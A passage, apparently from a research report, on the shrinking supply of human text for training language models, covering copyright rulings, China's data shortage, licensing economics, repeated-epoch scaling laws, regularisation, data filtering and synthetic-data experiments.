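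The most important open question for the price of text is which market a court should examine for harm. In 2025 the trial judge in the Ross case held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Mills reads the appeals ruling the same way, as ending fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In Brinsa's more detailed account, the harm was to Westlaw's own market for legal research, which is a much narrower basis. Under the broad rule, every licence a lab signs would help prove that a market exists and so weaken the defence of labs that haven't paid. Both California judges rejected the reasoning behind the broad rule as circular, since an owner can lose licence fees only if the law already requires a licence.

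Williams (2026) reported in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that American courts had not settled the matter. Mills writes that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, partly under the US law against circumventing technical protections. If this new legal argument succeeds, some website barriers could gain the legal force that robots.txt lacks.

### China's shortage and its plan

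Chinese developers have less native-language text on the open web. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites W3Techs figures that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The exact share is doubtful because estimates for English differ widely. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which do not share data with outside developers. Chinese publishers have started to ban AI training on their text.

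So the Chinese shortage is partly one of access. Tencent and ByteDance, which own the two apps, also train models and may be able to use writing that their rivals cannot. The shortage has not stopped Chinese labs from assembling large training sets; DeepSeek's has 45 trillion tokens. It may affect how well a model can answer questions about Chinese life and institutions more than whether a lab can train one at all.

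In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a draft plan to increase the supply of training data. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reports that the plan aims for validated datasets by 2028 in manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance, healthcare and other sectors. These would include code, images, audio and video as well as text. The plan mostly covers industrial records, which would help with knowledge that never reached the web but would do less for a developer who wants more ordinary Chinese prose.

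### Who gains when text costs money

Text from the open web used to cost a lab little beyond the work of collecting and cleaning it. A licence adds a fixed cost, because a flat annual fee is the same however many people use the resulting model. Liu and Duan note that any number of firms can use the same data without using it up, so its scarcity comes from property rights. An owner can therefore license one archive to every lab, or charge one lab more for exclusive access.

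Blocking, licences and lawsuits all favour large labs. Google pays Reddit about 22 times as much each year as it would cost to rent the chips for Olmo 3's entire training. Some news sites already block the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner has paid. Longpre told Nature in 2024 that academics would suffer most from such deals. Large firms can also bear the cost of lawsuits more easily. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and stayed in business, whereas Ross closed in 2021, five years before its appeal was decided, and blamed the expense of the litigation.

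Google's search crawler also collects training data, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. This gives Google a further advantage, because few sites can do without its search traffic. In April 2024, the sites that barred this crawler held only 1% of the tokens in C4's largest domains. Cloudflare's new controls would block the crawler for any publisher that chooses to block training, but that publisher would also lose its traffic from Google search.

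However, new restrictions do not remove existing copies. Common Crawl has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008, and a new lab can download them for free. Labs that ran their own crawls before 2023 may also hold pages that Common Crawl missed and that owners have since closed. Older pages also contain less machine-written text. Lorica cites a finding that more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship.

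A lab can also ignore the restrictions and pay nothing unless somebody sues and wins. A little-known lab has an advantage even if it obeys them, because site owners mostly block crawlers they have heard of. In the 2024 audit, Cohere, a smaller developer, faced full restrictions on 4.9% of the tokens in C4's largest domains, less than a fifth of the share for OpenAI. Cloudflare's default reduces this advantage by blocking crawlers according to their purpose, as long as Cloudflare can identify them.

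On balance the change probably favours large labs, but mainly for recent news, forum posts and private archives. Most of a pretraining set can still come from old public pages, which cost a new lab no more than they cost Google. Whether the extra expense keeps new labs out depends on how it compares with the price of chips.

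## Experiments on training with a fixed amount of text

A developer who can't get more text, or won't pay for it, can use more computation on the text it already has. It can repeat the text for more epochs, train a larger model, or change the training method so that the model learns more from each pass. To study these options, researchers simulate a shortage. They limit training to a fixed collection of text, often only a few hundred million tokens, and measure how far extra computation can lower the loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on.

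### What a repeated token is worth

Most of this work builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters with a single pass over 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size with four passes over 44 billion, so that both processed the same total. Repetition raised the loss by only 0.5%.

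To put a value on repeated text, they assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

**D′ = U + U × R₀ × (1 − e^(−R/R₀))**

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, so four epochs means R = 3. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect in one epoch. R₀ is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses its value. Its estimated value from the training runs is 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. For four epochs, 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) is 2.7, plus 1 for the first pass, so the text is worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text.

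| Epochs | Value as a multiple of the distinct text | Value of the last epoch, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 0.2% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

A lab that trains on 10 trillion unique tokens for four epochs processes 40 trillion tokens and gets the benefit of 37 trillion unique ones. At 16 epochs it processes 160 trillion and gets the benefit of 106 trillion, and after that the returns fall quickly. By this formula, three to six epochs are enough to reach the multiplier of 3 to 5 in the 2024 forecast, so that multiplier is a cautious use of the result.

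Muennighoff and colleagues also tested computer code as a substitute for scarce text. Replacing up to half of the English text with Python did not lower the models' scores on language tasks.

The formula has a known gap. It lets the benefit of repetition fade to nothing but never turn negative. In practice, a model that repeats its text too often starts to overfit, which means that it memorises particular passages and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs and left the outliers out when they estimated R₀. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs in and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is

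**L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U**

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which increases with the number of repeats and the size of the model and decreases with the amount of distinct text. P is a constant estimated from the runs.

The two formulas lead to different training plans. For 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula gives a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the fullest version of the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The new formula also fits the published 2023 runs better than the original does.

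Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. So overtraining increases the need for text, but it also lets a developer repeat that text more times.

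The best number of epochs also depends on the size of the model. With the collection fixed at a billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This explains some of the conflicting advice in the field, since the same drop will not appear in a study that gives its larger models more text. Going through one part of the collection several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

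### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on computing

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go when text is the only constraint. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,600 books.

The first experiments used the ordinary recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. A model with 300 million parameters improved for several epochs and then got worse. Larger models hardly helped, even with the number of epochs chosen separately for each size, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely reason is overfitting, because a model with several parameters per token can store much of the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The lowest loss with this recipe was about 3.75.

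The remedy was stronger regularisation, a general term for methods that discourage memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if many passages keep reinforcing it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models here was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs all retuned, every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed the curve 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. On this curve, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues also found in their own runs that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

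Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts with different random parameters and trains on the passages in a different order, so it may pick up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 that a single model could reach at any size. Extrapolating the trend to infinitely many members gave 3.34, or 3.27 when each member trained for longer with less weight decay. Extrapolating to infinitely large members as well gave 3.17.

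Kim and colleagues convert these losses into data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. They report 2.29 for strong regularisation and 5.17 for the full combination. Both figures are estimates for infinitely large models or ensembles, and the second depends on a curve fitted to the output of another fitted curve. The gains for models they actually trained, which are safer figures, were 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text, so all these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

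An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as one member, which would be a serious drawback in a commercial product. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, removes most of that cost. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best conventionally trained single model, keeping 83% of the improvement. Distillation helped even when the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student.

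The improvement also appeared in a more realistic model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which the team trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model that used all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. Some of the gain came from ordinary tuning. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

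### Slowrun and the price in computing

Q Labs has turned the same problem into a public benchmark called Slowrun. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web text, and compete for the lowest loss on held-out text, with essentially no limit on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters had reached a loss that a standard model would need a billion tokens to match, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

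In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised this to 12.9 with an ensemble that took less compute to train and had better members. They saved a copy of the model every two epochs during a few long runs, instead of training every member from scratch. After each save, they raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution. They also trained each new copy to match the predictions of the one before it, and weighted each copy by how much it improved the ensemble's predictions on held-out text. The method matched their 256-epoch ensemble of eight separate models after about 56 epochs.

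These gains take enormous amounts of computing. The table below uses the 6ND rule to estimate how much, based on the reported model sizes and epochs, and compares each estimate with a single compute-optimal epoch on the same text. The estimates leave out the extra work of matching one copy to another and assume 16 epochs for each of the five models. The data-efficiency figures for the two collections are not comparable, because each study measured gains against its own ordinary recipe.

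| Method | Distinct text | FLOP | Multiple of one compute-optimal epoch | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 200 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 | 2.1 |
| Five such models | 200 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11,000 | 3.75 |
| Eight 1.8-billion-parameter models | 100 million | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 92,000 | 10 |
| q0, 960 epochs | 100 million | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 350,000 | 12.9 |

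Suppose a lab with 10 trillion distinct tokens copied the one of these that used the least compute, in the same proportions. It would need a model with 70 trillion parameters and about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 70 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The gain would be equivalent to having 2.1 times as much text, which would cover about ten months of growth in demand at the historical rate. This estimate is rough, because nobody has tested whether the proportions hold at that scale, and a lab could get much of the gain with a smaller model. But it suggests that these methods need many more chips to make up for a modest shortage of text.

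### Noise, hidden words and diffusion models

Another way to get more out of repeated text is to change it slightly on each pass. Diffusion language models do this by design. In the most common kind, the training software hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to fill them in. The software hides different tokens on each pass, so the model rarely gets the same exercise twice. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and reveals them over several steps.

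*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits scaling formulas for diffusion language models, based on runs with up to 11 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens. When trained for a single epoch, a diffusion model needs two to five times as much text as an ordinary model with the same computation, but it can go through that text many more times before it overfits. The paper's formula puts the limit for a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens at about 1,100 epochs, an extrapolation far beyond the runs.

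Several studies, including *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), concluded that diffusion models do better than ordinary next-token models when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that much of this advantage came from weak regularisation in the next-token models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are roughly level. On present evidence, a shortage of text is not a good reason to abandon next-token models.

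Hiding tokens helped a little when Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. With strong weight decay already in use, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

Their runs also showed a fault in the Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for model size and amount of text. Under that formula, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the experiments, the loss fell more for the large models. Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which model size and amount of text interact, and it fits their results and those of Kim and colleagues better. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a shortage of text will hurt the developers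 of the biggest models most.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of altering the training text for a model with 150 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 75 million tokens. With plain repetition, the best loss was 4.015, at epoch 16. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss to 3.841, and hiding 15% lowered it to 3.910. Training half the time on passages in reverse order also gave 3.910. The best combination reached 3.805 by using random replacement at a lower rate, reversed passages and occasional prediction of a token further ahead. Moving a piece from the middle of each passage to the end brought little benefit, and the model still overfitted early.

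The total improvement of 0.21 is much larger than the 0.03 that Xu and colleagues got from hiding tokens. But Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual setting, so much of their gain might disappear against a well-regularised baseline, as most of the diffusion advantage did.

### Artificial sequences before text

Some researchers have tried to save text by first training a model on sequences that a simple program can produce without limit. One kind consists of nested brackets, in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. Another records the changing states of a grid whose cells all follow the same rule. Neither contains language, but both might teach a model to track structure over long distances. Earlier work reported that training on the grids before text lowered perplexity by 5.7% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model.

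Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* and got a similar gain, 5.4%. They then changed how they set the model's random starting parameters. This improved the text-only model more than the other model and closed the gap between them.

They also asked whether artificial sequences are a good use of a fixed computing budget. With 100 million tokens of real text and 10¹⁸ FLOP, repeating the text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial sequences they tried. When they gave the artificial stage extra computation instead of taking it from the text stage, it helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion. The models also forgot most of what they had learned from the sequences once training on text began. Because the sequences had no meaning, these results reveal little about text that models write or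 rewrite.

### Strict filtering against a larger collection

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it more, which can cancel the benefit of filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by making five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter removed pages that lacked a few common English words and kept about half of the tokens, while the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many epochs and measured the loss on three cleaner collections, including one of educational web pages.

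For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample overtook all five once training had gone on long enough. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its defeat is not very surprising, but the defeat of the loose filters is more telling. The paper concludes that, given enough computing, "the best data filter is no data filter".

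They then added twice as many tokens again from other pages, with the words in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters ended up with a lower loss. Even a shuffled page shows which words tend to occur together. They explain the effect of size by saying that a large model has room to keep the patterns of bad text apart from those of good text, while in a small model the two interfere. False statements that look like good text could still do damage, but in a small check of factual topics, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

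The result matters to the claim that high-quality text is running out, because it means the quality a page needs to be worth using depends on the model and on how often better text has been repeated. A lab that has already trained for four epochs on its best text can go through it a fifth time or move on to pages it had rejected. Each further repeat is worth less than the last, so at some point the rejected pages become the better choice, and that point comes sooner for larger models. DCLM-Baseline, the open collection that the strictest filter reproduces, has 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. A lab that used it up would still have many pages to fall back on, so the shortage would gradually lower the average quality of its training text instead of suddenly ending the supply.

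Filtering is still worthwhile for now, because the training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises quickly as the collection grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook a common filter after about one epoch on the sample of 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. Extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake the filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Some looser filter should become worthwhile well before that. Reflection, for example, found that larger test models did best with more tiers of text.

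Other evidence supports moderate filtering. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of German, comparing filtered text repeated several times with text picked at random. The filtered text gave better results, although repetition helped only when the text was good enough. This fits the results of Mohri and colleagues, since a small model with a limited training budget gains little from weak pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filters help mainly by removing bad pages at scale. A tiny selection of excellent pages is poor pretraining material because it lacks variety.

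### How well the results carry over to larger runs

Almost all of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 450,000 times as much text as a Slowrun entry can use. Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch run, among the largest here, took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 50,000 times as much.

The finding that a few epochs do little harm has the broadest support, because separate teams have found it in models from 23 million to 8.7 billion parameters, with different designs and text collections. Experiments support the overfitting penalty for collections of 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The gain in data efficiency stayed about the same, and their fitted curves suggest that it would persist, but their experiments, including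 the main one, cover only an eightfold range, which is narrow for a forecast about trillions of tokens. Mohri and colleagues varied the size of their collection by a factor of 15 and then extrapolated by a factor of 24,000.

The Slowrun results and those of Chen and colleagues each come from a single collection size. They may not hold at other sizes, since a benefit found with the artificial sequences at 100 million tokens was gone at a billion.

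Besides the difference in size, the ensemble experiments used models with several parameters for every token of text, whereas commercial developers use many tokens for every parameter. Most of the experiments also used dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. The largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, and it is not clear whether overfitting in those depends on the active parameters or the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so the answer could change the safe number of epochs considerably. Reflection repeated text only modestly for Beam and stayed within the range where the evidence is good.

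## Experiments on text written by models

When repeating its existing text no longer helps, a developer can have a model write more. How much this synthetic data eases the shortage depends on how useful each token of it is for training compared with a token of human text.

### Three ways to make training text

The most common method is rewriting. The developer asks a model to restate a web page in the style of an encyclopaedia, or to turn it into questions and answers, and then trains the next model on both versions. In his lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity output in 2019. The rewrite changes the wording but keeps the state, the year and the amounts. He also summarises an early test, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), in which 85 billion tokens of rewritten text were about as useful as 300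 billion tokens of web text alone.

In textbook-style generation, which Microsoft's Phi models made popular, a model writes new text without starting from an existing page. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took random keywords from the web and had a model with 7 billion parameters write chapters about them, averaging 450 tokens and often ending with exercises. Both the facts and the mistakes come from the generator's own parameters. Tramel objects that somebody has to list everything a model should know, and that the list never ends.

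The third method is to have a model attempt many problems and keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check. This works well for code because a computer can run it. For Phi-4, Microsoft had a model write problems to fit existing code, and kept the pairs that matched. NVIDIA has models translate Python functions into C++, and running the C++ can expose translation errors. Reinforcement learning relies on similar checkers, but this method uses the accepted solutions as pretraining text.

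### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against synthetic data. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into passages of 64 tokens and had the model continue each passage for another 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained a second model on that collection, had it write another collection for the next model, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, and their own writing drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

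Some of this decline comes from sampling alone. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain bridge, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bridge, in which case a model trained only on those pages cannot learn about it. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, and after enough generations of models trained this way, the text becomes nearly uniform.

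The experiment was harsher than normal practice. Each generation's text entirely replaced the previous collection, and the team generated it with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so reduces variety faster than ordinary sampling. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on model-written text get worse because that text replaces the earlier data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Models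 trained on a purely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of text alone did not explain the difference.

They also worked out why in a simple case, a chain of linear models. If *s* is the error of the model trained on real data, the error after *n* generations is roughly as follows.

| What happens to the old data | Error after *n* generations | After 100 generations |
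|---|---|---|
| New data replace them | n × s | 100 s |
| New data replace them, in growing amounts | s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) | 5.2 s |
| New data join them | at most s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) | 1.6 s |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65 however many generations follow. *Position* (2025), a paper on this debate, notes that the human share of an accumulating collection still falls towards zero. So keeping the human text seems to matter more than keeping its share high.

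The experiment has its own weakness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text was already synthetic, and stories at a kindergarten reading level have few rare facts to lose. Image models in the same study got slowly worse even when old data stayed in the collection. But labs have no reason to delete their human text, and most synthetic pretraining text is a rewrite of a human page, so it contains information from outside the model. Collapse is a bigger risk for anyone who starts a new crawl today and can't tell which pages a model wrote.

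### Mixing human and synthetic text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, using different mixtures of web text and text written by models. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds stayed behind.

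The speed-up somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the comparison was with unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, and a good filter alone would have produced part of the gain.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten text with a tougher baseline, the filtered collection DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half human and half rewritten. Turning pages into maths problems raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 13.8 to 15.3, and turning them into tables raised it to 14.8. Several older styles of rewriting, including an imitation of Wikipedia, scored below DCLM.

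They found the best synthetic share to be 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues found, probably because they measured benchmark scores while Kang's group measured loss on ordinary text. Text written as questions and answers resembles a test. In one comparison, the table format raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. A developer who looks only at benchmarks could easily add too much synthetic text.

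Their result on poor pages bears more directly on the supply of text. A model trained on FineWeb's best pages scored 11.8, and one trained on its worst pages scored 8.8. When the team replaced half of the best pages with rewritten versions of the worst, the score rose to 13.0. Rewriting good pages worked even better, but rewriting poor ones could make usable some of the 60% to 90% of web text that the 2024 forecast assumed developers would discard.

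In both studies, the largest text-generating models gave little or no improvement over mid-sized ones, though Niklaus and colleagues put the useful minimum at about 1 billion parameters and Kang and colleagues found 8 billion better than 3 billion. Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. Qwen 3 followed the maths instructions perfectly but opened 115 of 1,000 outputs with the same words. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but models trained on its text performed better.

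### Rewriting a fixed collection

These experiments did not limit the supply of human text, so they measured how much model-written text speeds up training, not how much it adds to the stock of training text. Three studies from 2026 did limit the supply of human text, and their results differ widely.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, returned to their earlier limit of 200 million tokens of human text. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrite each page up to 32 times, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and rewrites together. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 before levelling off, the same improvement as from having 1.48 times as much human text. This was in addition to the gains from careful repetition and strong weight decay. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totalled about 3.7 billion,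 but they lowered the loss only as much as 96 million more human tokens would have, so a synthetic token was about a fortieth as useful as a human one.

Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64. Splitting the page and inserting model-written reasoning that leads from each part to the next raised it to 1.80.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small text generator. They rewarded it for good prose, for staying faithful to the source and for writing text that the model being trained had not yet mastered. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the generator and produced a new batch. For a model with 2 billion parameters and 4 billion tokens of human text, repeating the human text worked as well as training on 21.8 billion fresh tokens, while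 their method worked as well as training on 73.9 billion. Their method also beat a model trained on 69.9 billion tokens of distinct human text.

That last result is a reason for caution. Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests. On one of them, HellaSwag, their model scored 53.9%, while the model trained on more human text scored 56.5%. Their generator had also been trained on far more text than the model it was helping. Without the special training to keep it faithful to its sources, the generator gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time when it turned pages into exercises.

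Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) reach the most pessimistic conclusions in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted a formula for the most that repeating or paraphrasing text endlessly could add. The table applies their fitted constants to a collection with 20 tokens per parameter and shows this maximum addition as a multiple of the original text.

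| Model size | Most that repetition adds | Most that paraphrasing adds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Based on these figures, paraphrasing is nearly useless for any model of commercial size. However, the last row extends the formula to a model nearly 12 times larger than any trained in the experiments, and the experiments used one small generator with simple instructions.

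Differences in the ratio of text to model size explain some of the disagreement. Yu and Xiong gave their models only 2 tokens of human text per parameter. Under the formula from Qin and colleagues, paraphrasing for a 2-billion-parameter model can add five times the original text at that ratio, compared with 0.15 times at 20 tokens per parameter. Rewriting seems to help most when a model has little text for its size. Large developers have far more, with hundreds of tokens per active parameter.

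### From billions of tokens to trillions

Developers already train models on text written by other models, although the experiments disagree. In 2023, Phi-1 was trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-like text. The table shows some later collections, with Tramel's figures for the first three.

| Model or collection | Synthetic tokens | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (2024) | 25 billion | All |
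| Phi-4 (2024) | About 400 billion | About 40% |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 1.9 trillion | 30% |
| FinePhrase (Niklaus and colleagues, 2026) | 486 billion | All |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 8.3 trillion | About 41%, if the developers used it all |

Rewriting made the jump to trillions of synthetic tokens possible. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) breaks Trinity's synthetic data down into 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. These were part of a 20 trillion token mix, of which the training run used 17 trillion. If the proportions stayed the same, the model was trained on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens.

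The share of model-written text is harder to work out from NVIDIA's disclosures. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 2.5 trillion new English tokens, but these combine fresh web pages with rewrites and translations. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, filtered and synthetic web text together made up 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 9.3 trillion tokens. NVIDIA also generates text to fill narrower gaps. *Nemotron 3 Super* added synthetic text on formal logic and economics, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English pages into twelve languages in its Indic programme.

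The computation and money needed to generate text are not much of an obstacle. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 15% of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole Nemotron-CC collection. FinePhrase took 14,700 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $60,000 per trillion tokens.

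The widespread use of synthetic text is weak evidence that it extends the supply, because developers may use it to improve quality or to prepare a model for later training. Sirovatka and colleagues credit Trinity's results to their curation as a whole, so the contribution of the synthetic part is unknown. Patel and Han say the labs obviously use synthetic data, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a collection without harming the model.

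### Where new information comes from

A model that only recombines the information it already contains cannot produce new facts about the world, so useful new information must come from another source.

Text written by a model can take its information from a source document. NVIDIA had a model write questions about facts in Wikipedia articles, then added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. Wikipedia already contained those facts, but a model that reads a fact once, in one sentence, practises recalling it only after that wording. If the sentence names a state and then gives an amount of electricity, a question that gives the amount and asks for the state makes the model practise the reverse. Part of the gain may also come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

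A stronger teacher model can pass on to its student what it learned from other text. This probably explains some of the gains in small experiments, where a generator trained on trillions of tokens wrote training text for a model limited to a few hundred million or a few billion. A frontier lab has no stronger teacher to use. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to hold if the generator learns from the same text as the student, and the earlier success of distillation between models of equal size supports this, but they did not train such a generator.

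A checker adds information by rejecting wrong answers. If one attempt in a thousand passes, identifying it adds about 10 bits of information that the generator did not have. A simulation can also show the consequences of actions that nobody has written about. Tramel considers simulated environments the least developed source of pretraining text.

Even so, some of this material may be valuable for more than the number of tokens it adds. In one experiment he cites, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on a trillion tokens, a fifth of them reasoning data. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32% on a programming test, compared with 13% for the version trained without that data. A firm that buys a base model for reinforcement learning therefore has reason to ask what synthetic text the model was trained on.

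### How far synthetic text stretches the supply

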